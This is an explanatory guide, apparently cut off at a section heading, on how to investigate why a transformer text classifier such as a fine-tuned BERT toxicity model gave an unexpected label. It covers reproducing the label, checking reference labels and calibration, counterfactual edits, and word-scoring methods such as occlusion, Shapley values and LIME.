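# How to find out why a transformer text classifier gave an unexpected label

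## Why a transformer's label cannot be traced by reading the model

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. Many text classifiers use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. They return a label and a confidence, the probability the model assigns to that label, but no reasons for the choice.

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, trained a classifier to label comments from Wikipedia's editors as toxic or non-toxic. The classifier was a version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, with 109 million adjustable numbers, or weights. It labelled 93% of the test comments correctly, but only about 10% of the comments are toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would reach about 90%. Ebert and colleagues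 sampled 200 of the classifier's errors and found 28 of them surprising, meaning that the text alone did not account for the label. One of the 28 was the test comment "dogs pee more than they poo". Its reference label, the label it carries in the dataset, is non-toxic, but the classifier labelled it toxic.

Researchers have tested most methods for explaining text classifiers on one of three tasks. In toxicity detection, the model classifies a comment as abusive or not. In sentiment classification, it classifies a text, often a film review, as positive or negative. In natural language inference, it predicts whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The sentiment data come mainly from IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, and SST-2, a set of short English sentences. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) still used SST-2 to compare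 explanation methods.

### From text to label

BERT gets from a comment to a label in few steps, and Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe them all in *BERT*. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. In the example, it keeps "Dogs" and "pee" whole but splits "poo"; Ebert and colleagues list "po" as one of the comment's tokens. The tokenizer also puts a special classification token in front of the text.

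Each token then becomes a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding. The model computes the embedding by adding three such lists, one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks which sentence the token belongs to when the input is a pair.

Twelve layers of attention then mix information between the tokens. In every layer, the model computes three lists from each token's numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by the keys of all tokens to get match scores, and turns these into shares that add up to 1. The token then receives the average of all the values, weighted by those shares. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, writes the operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into shares. The model adds the result to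 the token's old numbers and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. After one layer, the numbers for "pee" already include information from "dogs" and "more". After twelve, every token's numbers have been mixed with those of the other tokens many times.

To choose the label, BERT uses only the 768 numbers now at the classification token, which represent the text. A final linear layer, the classification head, has 768 weights for each label. It multiplies each number by the corresponding weight and adds the products to get that label's score. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores were 1.2 for toxic and −0.3 for non-toxic, their exponentials would be about 3.32 and 0.74. Dividing 3.32 by their sum gives 0.82, so the classifier would report "toxic" with a confidence of 0.82. The confidence depends only on the gap between the scores, here 1.5, so scores of 11.2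 and 9.7 would produce the same confidence.

In GPT-2 and similar models, which process text from left to right, the classification head uses the last token instead of the first. The transformer baselines in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) still follow the same general design, a pre-trained model with one linear layer on top.

### A classifier that people can read

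Anyone who has the weights can repeat this arithmetic, but doing so may not explain why the model chose the label. A comparison with an older kind of classifier shows what is missing. *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) defines a linear bag-of-words classifier as one that represents a text by how often each word occurs and ignores the order. The classifier holds one weight for each word and label, adds up the weights of the words present for each label, and picks the label with the highest total.

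With two labels, each word needs only one number, its weight for toxic minus its weight for non-toxic. Suppose these are 1.4 for "pee", 0.9 for "poo", −0.3 for "dogs" and zero for the other words, with a constant of −0.5. The total is 1.5, which again gives a confidence of 0.82. This time the calculation itself explains the label. "Pee" contributed 1.4, and without it the total would be 0.1 and the confidence 0.52. The word would have the same weight in any other comment. In Naive Bayes, a classifier of this kind, the weights come from counting how often each word occurs under each label, so an investigator can look up the training comments that contain "pee" to see why its weight is so high.

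*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. By that definition, the bag-of-words classifier is about as interpretable as any model can be, at least while its vocabulary stays manageable.

The accuracy gap between a transformer and a simpler, traceable classifier depends on the data. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, 2025) compared twelve methods on 22 datasets. Large language models beat traditional classifiers by 7.1% on average and small transformers by 1.9%, but they ran 590 times slower than the traditional classifiers. The amount of training data matters a great deal. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a pre-trained encoder led a linear classifier built on counts of short word and letter sequences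 by 21.1 percentage points when both had 5% of the training rows. With all the rows, the lead was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, reports a macro-averaged score of 0.911 for a fine-tuned transformer and 0.868 for logistic regression on word and letter sequences. Someone with plenty of labelled text and a strong need for reasons might therefore do without the transformer, but that option isn't available to a person trying to explain a label from a transformer already in use.

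### Why the same reading fails for a transformer

In a transformer, no weight belongs to "pee" in the way that 1.4 did. The word's embedding is a fixed list of numbers, but its effect on the score depends on the words around it. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that no setting of the weights can turn a transformer, however many layers it has, into a sum of word weights, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output. Their argument uses texts that repeat a single word. A classifier that adds up word weights must score "perfect perfect" higher than "perfect", and "perfect perfect perfect" higher again by the same amount. An attention layer instead computes an average, with shares that add up to 1. The average of identical lists is that same list however many copies go in, so the output does not change.

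The proof leaves out position embeddings, which could in principle let a model count repetitions, so Leemann and colleagues also tested ordinary models with them. They generated texts from ten words whose true weights they had fixed in advance, trained transformers on these texts, and then fed them the word "perfect" repeated several times. The transformers' scores hardly changed with repetition, while those of simple networks without attention closely followed the straight line implied by the weights. The researchers also gave BERT two passages from real film reviews, first separately and then joined, and the score of the joined text was not the sum of the two separate scores. The theorem still allows a sum of word scores to roughly match the classifier on texts very close to a given one, and methods that score words rely on this local match.

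Reading the representation instead of the words is also difficult, because its 768 dimensions have no names. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to name some. They looked up the sentences that gave the highest values for neuron 221, one dimension of BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to stand for song titles. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and opened with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

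Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, so neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single neurons, 82% of the sets for random mixtures of all 768 dimensions, and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. A single dimension is therefore no more natural a unit of meaning than a random mixture. The study covered only 25 neurons, in a BERT model that had not been trained for any classification task, so the average of 2.5 may not hold for a toxicity classifier. The result is still a reason not to name a dimension after a clear pattern seen in only one dataset.

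The training examples are harder still to recover. When developers adapt BERT to a task, the only new part is the head, which has 1,536 weights for two labels. About 110 million other weights come from earlier training on books and Wikipedia, but the adaptation, known as fine-tuning, adjusts all the weights. Ebert and colleagues trained for up to 35,000 steps with 16 examples in each. Every step slightly changes weights throughout the network, by amounts that depend on those 16 examples and on the weights left by all the earlier steps. Whatever the classifier learned from the training comments with "pee" in them is spread over millions of small changes and mixed with the effects of every other comment, and the finished weights contain no record of which comment caused which change.

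### Two senses of "black box"

People call transformers black boxes for two largely unrelated reasons, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses the term in both senses. It calls BERT-like models black boxes because of their complexity, even when every weight is visible. In its table of explanation methods, "black-box" describes methods that only run the model and examine its output. Ebert and colleagues' classifier was a black box in the first sense, even to its own developers. A commercial moderation service that accepts a comment and returns a label is a black box in both senses.

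The distinction determines which methods an investigator can use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into levels, which apply to a surprising label as follows.

| Access | What the investigator has | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Labels, and often confidences, for any text submitted | Changing the text and watching the label; scoring words by removing them |
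| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as representations | Comparing texts by their representations |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and the means to retrain | Scoring words by gradients; probing or altering parts of the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation | Searching the training data for wrong labels and shortcuts |

The last row, access to the training data, is separate from the levels of model access above it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically does not include the training data, so someone who downloads a public classifier may never see any of the examples it was trained on. Looking up the most similar training examples requires both the data and the model's representations, and estimating which examples influenced a label usually requires the data and the gradients. Casper and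 colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which outsiders may run any procedure on a model but cannot copy its weights.

Researchers disagree about how well a model's outputs alone can explain its behavior. Casper and colleagues consider explanations from black-box access often unreliable, partly because the results depend on which inputs the investigator thinks to try. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends such access as the necessary minimum because it shows how the system in question behaves. Both points apply to a single odd label. Querying the classifier shows whether "dogs eat more than they poo" is still labeled toxic, but not which training comments led to that label.

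### What may lie behind a surprising label

An unexpected label may have nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning. The reference label may be wrong. Ebert and colleagues list the comment "failure at life loser" among their classifier's errors because the dataset labels it non-toxic and the classifier labeled it toxic, but most readers would agree with the classifier. The text may also be ambiguous, so that careful people would disagree about it. Madsen and colleagues use the line "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", which both praises and faults the film. Its reference label is negative, but the invented classifier in their example gives that label a probability of only 0.18.

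Other causes are in the training data. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair text models. Most of the faults in those studies were of a few kinds. Some training examples have the wrong label, and the classifier learns from them too. More often, the data contain a shortcut, a pattern that goes with a label without being a good reason for it. In a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, for example, certain punctuation marks are more common in some topics because of who wrote the posts, and classifiers use the punctuation to guess the topic.

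Ebert and colleagues found several shortcuts in their own data. At least 12% of the IMDB reviews contain a rating such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the label. Their toxicity classifier gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic, apparently because of one word.

Finally, the text may be unlike anything in the training data. The Polish safety classifier in *Baszta* scored 0.911 on held-out data similar to its training data, but 0.496 on a test set from a different source. The linear classifier fell about as steeply, from 0.868 to 0.462, so readable weights don't make a classifier more reliable on unfamiliar text.

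These causes overlap, since a few mislabelled examples can create a shortcut, and a shortcut does most harm on text the training data did not cover. They also need different repairs. A wrong reference label can be corrected without changing the classifier, but fixing a shortcut requires new or altered training data. In the dog example, the reference label seems right and the sentence is clear, so the remaining possible cause is the training data. The similar training comments that Ebert and colleagues retrieved suggest that the word "pee" led to the unexpected label.

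### Kinds of evidence, and what makes an explanation faithful

A transformer's weights cannot be read as an explanation of its output, so investigators collect evidence indirectly. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, group the methods by whether they attribute an output to features of the input (for text, words or tokens), to training examples, or to internal components of the model, such as neurons and attention heads. They argue that these methods differ less than their separate research communities suggest. In each case, investigators can remove something and see what changes, use gradients to estimate the change without removing anything, or fit a simple linear model to the results of many removals. The methods differ in how practical they are, however, largely because removing a word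 takes one more run of the classifier, while removing a training example strictly means training the classifier again.

Nearest-neighbour explanations also use the training data. They find the training examples whose representations are closest to that of the text, so they measure similarity. Zhang and colleagues' training-data methods instead estimate influence, which is how much the output would change if an example had been absent or had counted for more. A neighbour may have shaped the label, but the classifier may also have reached the same label without it.

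Evidence of any of these kinds can persuade without being true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. A component trained on human-written reasons to explain labels in English will tend to produce plausible text, but nothing in that training ties the text to the model's computation. The paper describes a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, worse than an obviously poor one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer was correct, and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

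An explanation can also be faithful to the classifier but sound implausible. Roughly one in a hundred of the Wikipedia comments is an automatic notice that begins "redirect talk:", and Ebert and colleagues found that their classifier apparently treats this opening as strong evidence that a comment is non-toxic. This sounds like an absurd reason to call a text harmless, but it may well be a faithful account of what the classifier does. In contrast, "The classifier reacted to the word 'pee'" sounds right immediately but may not be faithful, so it needs a test, such as replacing the word and running the comment again.

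## First checks: is it an error, and what changes the label?

Replacing "pee" in the dog comment and rerunning the classifier is a useful test only if the recorded label is wrong and came from running this classifier on this text. Four checks settle these points. The first three take minutes, and the fourth needs other people.

### Reproducing the label

The investigator first runs the text through the same version of the classifier, with the same weights, tokenizer and text-cleaning code, and compares the label and confidence with the recorded ones. A retrained model can give different labels even if its accuracy has not changed. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* describes four fine-tuning runs of a classifier called Laya on the same 2,818 rows, with only the random seed changed. Accuracy stayed between 86.8% and 86.9%, but 9.5% of the answers on the test texts changed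 from one run to another.

A rerun that matches the recorded result rules out a faulty record and a changed model. If the results differ by more than the last decimals of the confidence, the investigator should find out what changed before going on, because every later test would otherwise examine the wrong model.

### Inspecting the text the model received

The next check is to turn the model's input tokens back into text and read them. Transformers have a maximum input length, and software often cuts off longer text without warning. Laya takes 512 tokens and reserves 192 of them for the question and the possible answers, which leaves 320 for the message. If the reason for a complaint appears only in the last paragraph, the model may never receive it. Cleaning code can also strip punctuation or emoji, and a tokenizer may split an unusual word into misleading pieces.

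Even if the input is complete and undamaged, the context may be missing. A reply often makes sense only next to the comment it answers. In the evaluation of *RECAST* (2021), an interactive tool for examining toxicity classifiers, participants edited Wikipedia comments to which the researchers had added short descriptions of the situation. A classifier usually gets no such description. Sometimes the missing context is specialist knowledge. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), a study of toxicity in programmers' code reviews, describes a model that marked "WTF" as toxic where it was the name of a Linux library.

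### Checking the label order and the threshold

A classification head produces scores in a fixed order, and a separate list gives each position a name. If the software loads that list in the wrong order, "toxic" and "non-toxic" are swapped. Running the classifier on a dozen texts with obvious labels will show whether this has happened, because a swap would reverse nearly all the predictions.

With two labels, software usually picks the one with a probability above 0.5, but developers can set another threshold. *ToxiSpanSE* reports a best threshold of 0.15 for a BERT model that marks individual words as toxic. At that threshold, a word with a toxic probability of 0.20 is labeled toxic, even though the model gives "non-toxic" a probability of 0.80. The threshold explains the label in such a case, so no further explanation of the model is needed.

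### Asking people to label the text blind

Several people should label the text without seeing the predicted or reference label, because seeing the prediction may lead them to look for reasons to accept or reject it. *TalkTag* (2026), which concerns error annotation in transcribed speech, reports a blinded review of all 44 test utterances where the model and the reference disagreed. The reviewers accepted both versions in 20 cases and preferred the model's version in 5, so more than half of the apparent errors were not clear errors.

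The reviewers need the dataset's own definitions, because labels with the same name can differ in meaning. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) documents this for emotion labels. In the same study, a language model reviewed 180 labelled texts that looked suspicious and 60 that did not, without seeing the classifiers' predictions. Including unsuspicious texts is a good precaution with human reviewers too, because they might otherwise assume that every label they see is wrong.

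If the reviewers all agree with the reference label, the classifier made an error. If they all agree with the predicted label, the reference label is probably wrong. The reviewers may also disagree with each other, and a single reference label doesn't show that kind of disagreement. Ebert and colleagues used a collection of 160,000 Wikipedia comments, each rated by about ten people on a five-step scale from very toxic to very healthy. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) turned these ratings into two labels by calling a comment toxic if at least three people rated it toxic and fewer rated it healthy. A comment with three votes for toxic, two for healthy and five for neither would therefore be labelled toxic. If a dataset includes the individual votes, the investigator should look them up.

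Annotators can disagree without anyone being careless. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators of toxic comments gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected slips and counted compatible answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but valid readings of the comment.

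Classifiers do worst on texts that annotators disagree about. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments for *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each one as sexist or not. Two fine-tuned transformers and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30–45% of the comments that divided the annotators, and on 9–23% of the unanimous ones. When a model is wrong on a divided comment, it has still agreed with one of the three annotators, so the error is a weak reason to search for a fault in the model.

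### How often reference labels are wrong

Label error rates in standard datasets vary widely. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious test labels, showed each flagged text to five crowd workers, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three supported it. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had several large language models label 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two experts then judged every example where the models contradicted the reference label, without seeing either label.

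Two sources from October 2026 add newer figures. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text whose tokens are labelled for names of people, places and organisations. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) covers all 400,000 items in a collection of scanned documents, so its figure is only loosely comparable with those for plain text.

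| Dataset | What the labels describe | Wrong labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20news | Topic of a newsgroup post | 1.09% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| CoNLL-2003 | Names in news text, per token | 1.20% | Lin and colleagues |
| IMDB | Sentiment of a film review | 2.90% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Amazon Reviews | Rating of a product review | 3.90% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| PAWS | Whether two sentences mean the same | 6.2% | Nahum and colleagues |
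| VitaminC | Whether evidence supports a claim | 8.1% | Nahum and colleagues |
| RVL-CDIP | Type of a scanned document | 10.5% | *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* |
| MNBM | Whether a summary fits its source | 16.9% | Nahum and colleagues |
| BEGIN | Whether a reply fits its source | 21.2% | Nahum and colleagues |

The figures from Northcutt and colleagues and from Nahum and colleagues are probably too low, since neither group checked labels that its models had accepted. The samples of 160 also leave a wide margin of error, and Nahum and colleagues put the lower bound for the whole of BEGIN at 15.8%. An average can also hide large differences between labels. In RVL-CDIP, 31% of the documents labelled "letter" were mislabelled, mostly because letters and memos are hard to tell apart, compared with only 4% of those labelled "file folder".

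Even a small rate of label errors can explain a large share of a classifier's apparent mistakes. The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, and Ebert and colleagues' classifier, at 93% accuracy, contradicts the reference label on about 1,750 of them. Northcutt and colleagues rejected 725 of the labels. If the classifier contradicted all 725, they would account for 41% of its apparent errors. But crowd workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173 of these reviews and reached no majority on the other 552, so most of the rejected labels belong to ambiguous reviews.

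To estimate the label error rate in a private dataset, someone has to relabel a sample. Lin and colleagues calculated how many of 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya experts would need to check to estimate the error rate within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. A standard formula for random samples required 4,154 checks. Lin and colleagues' method typically needed 603, because it samples more records from the groups with the least certain labels and then corrects for the uneven sampling.

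### What the confidence can and cannot tell

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort test texts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of texts in its bin. Laya had an expected calibration error of 7.0% when trained on all its training rows.

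Training can change calibration far more than accuracy. With only 143 training rows, Laya had a calibration error of 6.7%. When the researchers trained on those rows for as many steps as they used for the full dataset, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance, but the calibration error rose to 20.6%. When the training data included deliberately wrong labels, the model became underconfident instead. A confidence of 0.82 therefore means little until the investigator has checked how often this classifier is right when its confidence is around 0.82.

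A confident error is a reason to recheck the reference label. When Nahum and colleagues' language models contradicted a reference label with over 95% confidence, the experts found the label wrong in more than two-thirds of cases. In one example from BEGIN, the source text called Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016. The dataset labelled the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with the source, but the models classified it as consistent with a confidence of 0.98.

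This result applies only partly to an ordinary classifier. Nahum and colleagues did not train their language models on the datasets, so the models could not have learned the labelling mistakes in them. A fine-tuned classifier may have learned such mistakes, and a shortcut can also make it very confident in a wrong label.

Low confidence is also poor evidence that a text is ambiguous. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether their models were less certain about comments the annotators had disagreed about. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned transformers scored between 0.58 and 0.67, a simple word-count classifier scored about 0.59, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored between 0.54 and 0.62.

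### Changing one thing at a time

Once the checks point to a real error, the investigator can start editing the text. Each edit should change only one thing, and the investigator should record the confidence as well as the label. The table shows such edits to the dog comment, with invented numbers. Its last column converts the probability p into the gap between the two labels' scores, ln(p/(1−p)).

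| Comment | Change | Probability of "toxic" (invented) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs pee more than they poo | None | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| cats pee more than they poo | "dogs" to "cats" | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| dogs poo more than they pee | Verbs swapped | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| dogs pee more than they defecate | "poo" to "defecate" | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| dogs urinate more than they poo | "pee" to "urinate" | 0.31 | −0.8 |
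| dogs urinate more than they defecate | Both verbs | 0.12 | −2.0 |

The animal and the word order hardly matter here. Replacing "pee" flips the label even though the sentence is still about the same thing, so the label depends on the word rather than the topic. Replacing "pee" lowers the gap by 2.3 and replacing "poo" lowers it by 0.5, but replacing both lowers it by 3.5, more than the sum of 2.8. Such interactions between words are expected in a transformer.

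The score gap helps because probabilities near 0 or 1 change little even when the gap changes a lot. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.95 lowers the gap by about 1.7 without changing the label, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 lowers it by only 0.4 but flips the label.

An investigator can also delete each word in turn and turn the changes into word scores, a more systematic version of the same idea.

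### Finding the smallest edit that flips the label

A label-flipping edit, also called a counterfactual, shows what would have had to be different for the classifier to choose the other label. The smallest such edit is the most informative, because every further change adds another possible cause. In the invented table, a one-word edit flips the label.

Language models can search for these edits automatically. A program hides part of the text, has a language model fill the gap to suit the other label, and runs the result through the classifier. It then repeats the search with smaller gaps and keeps the version that flips the label with the fewest changes. A chatbot can also write dozens of one-word variants, but it can't reliably predict which ones will flip the label, so each still has to be run through the classifier.

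*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that starts with real texts that the classifier gives the opposite label and works toward the original text. A neural network turns these texts and the original into lists of numbers, and the program picks points in between and turns them back into sentences. The classifier labels the new sentences, and the program repeats the process from those that still have the opposite label but are closer to the original, until it finds none closer. Because people can't interpret the neural network this method relies on, Cai and colleagues also built a version that edits words directly, guided by the words around them.

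### Testing many sentences

An edit to one sentence may only show a quirk of that sentence, so a template test repeats the comparison across many sentences. The investigator writes frames such as "My [animal] had to [verb] in the garden", fills them with ten animals and the verbs "pee" and "urinate", and decides on the correct label before running the classifier. If the classifier labels most of the "pee" sentences toxic and none of the "urinate" sentences, it has a general problem with the word "pee". Ebert and colleagues mention CheckList, a method from 2020, as another way to look for a model's weaknesses before they cause trouble.

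Existing comments can replace templates. Ebert and colleagues took ten words that their toxicity classifier seemed to rely on and inserted each one at a random place in 10,000 non-toxic comments. Inserting one word raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.41 on average. When they masked the same words in toxic comments, the probability fell by 0.34 on average.

The same experiment shows why single examples mislead. Inserting words for social groups from a published list raised the probability of a toxic label by only 0.06 on average. This does not support a general rule that such words trigger the label, although the harmless sentence with the word "gay" that the classifier scored as toxic might suggest one. Some words on the list may still have a larger effect, and "gay" may still be a problem in some sentences.

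### How edits mislead

Cai and colleagues object to edits that only drop words, because words in a sentence depend on each other. No one would write the comment "Dogs more than they poo", and the classifier's response to such fragments may have little to do with how it treats real comments. Ebert and colleagues accept that inserting words at random can produce ungrammatical text, but this doesn't worry them much for Wikipedia comments, many of which are ungrammatical anyway. That argument would be weaker for edited film reviews or legal documents.

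Natural edits can change too much. "Urinate" is more formal than "pee", and the tokenizer may split it differently, so the flip could reflect formality as much as the word itself. Trying the informal "wee" as well would help to separate the two. A chatbot's rewrite may also correct spelling or soften the tone, so the investigator should compare the two versions word by word. Some edits change the correct label. For example, "you pee more than dogs" may well be an insult, in which case "toxic" is the right label.

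A word may matter even if replacing it has no effect. If "pee" and "poo" were each enough to produce the label, replacing only one would change little. You would have to replace both to see that they matter.

### When the classifier returns only a label

Some services return a label without a confidence score. Editing the text then shows only whether the label changes, and the investigator may not know what "label 1" stands for. *Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method for working out what each label means from the returned labels alone.

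The method starts with seed words from WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning, and moves from abstract words to specific ones. For each word, a language model writes a sentence and the classifier labels it, which produces a pool of sentences for every label. If a label is rare, the method adds related words, paraphrases, and sentences from a collection of harmful text.

A sentence generator then expands the pools. It turns a sentence into numbers, adds random noise and turns the result back into a slightly different sentence. For each sentence, the program searches for the largest amount of noise at which most variants, for example 70%, keep the original sentence's label. It gives priority to sentences that keep their label under a lot of noise, resemble others with the same label and differ from those with other labels. Finally, a language model reads the selected sentences and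 proposes short descriptions of the label, and a second model checks how many of the sentences fit each description.

Du and colleagues tested the method on five public classifiers, for emotion, sentiment, spam, toxicity and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety rules). They generated 100 sentences per label and counted how many the classifier gave the intended label. The average was 92.24%, ranging from 86.6% for sentiment to 96.0% for spam. The method partly guarantees a high figure, because it limits the noise to amounts that mostly preserve the label. Sentences that reliably get the label may still cover only part of what it includes.

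The descriptions are less dependable than the generated sentences. For emotions, they nearly match the real labels, with "joy, cheerfulness" for joy. But the method described toxic comments as "irrationality, harm", legitimate messages in the spam classifier as "brightness, cleanliness", and jailbreaks as "fulfillment, prerequisites", which doesn't reveal the task. An investigator should therefore read the sentences and not rely on the descriptions.

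Du and colleagues also tried the method on an undocumented two-label classifier from Hugging Face. Sentences with label 0 were mostly critical, such as one about a company policy that was "quite nasty to employees". Sentences with label 1 were mostly favourable, including one about a surprisingly delicious meal. The researchers concluded that the classifier detects sentiment. A comparison with the five known classifiers supported this only weakly, since label 0 had a similarity of 0.36 to "very negative" and 0.31 to legitimate messages in the spam classifier. They had no documentation to check the conclusion against, so the best evidence for it is the contrast between the two sets of sentences.

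## Scoring the words of the input, and testing the scores

The dog comment has six words, so an investigator can edit them one by one. A typical IMDB review has about 200, so it may be unclear where to start. Word-scoring methods give each word or token a number for how much it contributed to the label, which gives the investigator a shortlist of words to edit.

Different methods often give the highest scores to different words, even for the same text and classifier. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports the scores from four methods for one film review. The token "eastwood" scored highest under one method, lowest under two and in the middle under the fourth. Someone who suspected that BERT was reacting to people's names would have found evidence both for and against it.

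### Removing one word, or averaging over many removals

The simplest method, called occlusion, removes one word, runs the classifier again and records the change:

score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here f is the classifier's output for the label of interest, either its probability or its raw score before softmax. The method needs only the classifier's confidence and one extra run per word. Instead of deleting the word, the investigator can replace it with a neutral token, such as the mask token that hides words during BERT's pre-training.

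An example with invented numbers shows why methods differ. A sentiment classifier gives these probabilities of "positive":

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.5 |
| not | 0.4 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not good | 0.2 |

Removing "good" from "not good" leaves "not", so the score of "good" is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Removing "not" leaves "good", so the score of "not" is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The negative score for "good" is accurate, though it may look wrong, because adding "good" to "not" lowers the classifier's probability of "positive" from 0.4 to 0.2.

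The Shapley value of a word is its average effect over all the orders in which the words could be added. If "good" is added first, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an effect of +0.4. If it is added after "not", the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2, an effect of −0.2. The average is +0.1. For "not", the two effects are −0.1 and −0.7, and the average is −0.4.

The two methods measure different things, and neither is wrong. Occlusion measures a word's effect in the full text, which matters to someone who wants to know whether deleting the word would help. Shapley values divide the difference in output between the full text and an empty one among the words, so 0.1 and −0.4 add up to −0.3, which is 0.2 − 0.5. The occlusion scores add up to −0.9, which is not the difference between any two of the four texts.

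Both sets of scores also fail to show the most important fact, that "not" reverses the effect of "good". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers this the chief difficulty with scoring words, since the meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show a negative film review whose decisive phrase is "very little positive". Most of the methods they compared tended to pick out "positive" or words near it, rather than the whole phrase.

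### Shapley values and LIME in practice

For a text of N words, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and v(S) is the classifier's output for a text with only the words in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which applies the method to models that take both images and text, lists four properties that only Shapley values have together. The scores add up to the full difference in output. Words that always have the same effect get the same score, and a word that never changes the output gets zero. A word's score for the sum of two outputs is the sum of its scores for each output.

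Exact Shapley values for N words need 2ᴺ runs, which is 64 for the dog comment but more than a million for a 20-word sentence from SST-2. *Shapley in Context* (2026) scores sections of companies' risk disclosures instead of words. These disclosures have five headings on average, so 32 runs are enough for a typical one. An investigator with a long document can score its paragraphs first and then the words of the paragraph that matters most.

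Software has to approximate the scores for single words. One approach adds the words one at a time, in random orders, and averages how much each word changes the model's output. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) identifies the number of model runs as the main bottleneck, especially for large transformers. FastSHAP avoids most of the runs by training a second network to predict the scores, but that network can make errors of its own.

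LIME, a method from 2016, makes many copies of the text with random words removed and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original text. The linear model's coefficients are the word scores.

KernelSHAP, part of the SHAP family of methods from 2017, fits the same kind of linear model as LIME but weights the copies differently, as *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) explains. LIME sets the weights by a rule of thumb. KernelSHAP gives a copy that keeps k of M words the weight (M − 1) / [C(M,k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. For six words, this is 0.17 for a copy that keeps one or five words and 0.03 for a copy that keeps three. With these weights and enough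 copies, the linear model's coefficients are the Shapley values.

The choice of weights can change the sign of a score. If all four texts in the "not good" example have equal weight, the linear model gives "good" +0.1 and "not" −0.4, the same as their Shapley values. If the empty text has zero weight because it is so unlike the original, the model gives "good" −0.2 and "not" −0.7, the same as their occlusion scores. LIME's score for "good" can therefore lie anywhere between −0.2 and +0.1, depending on a weight setting that few users look at.

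### Gradients

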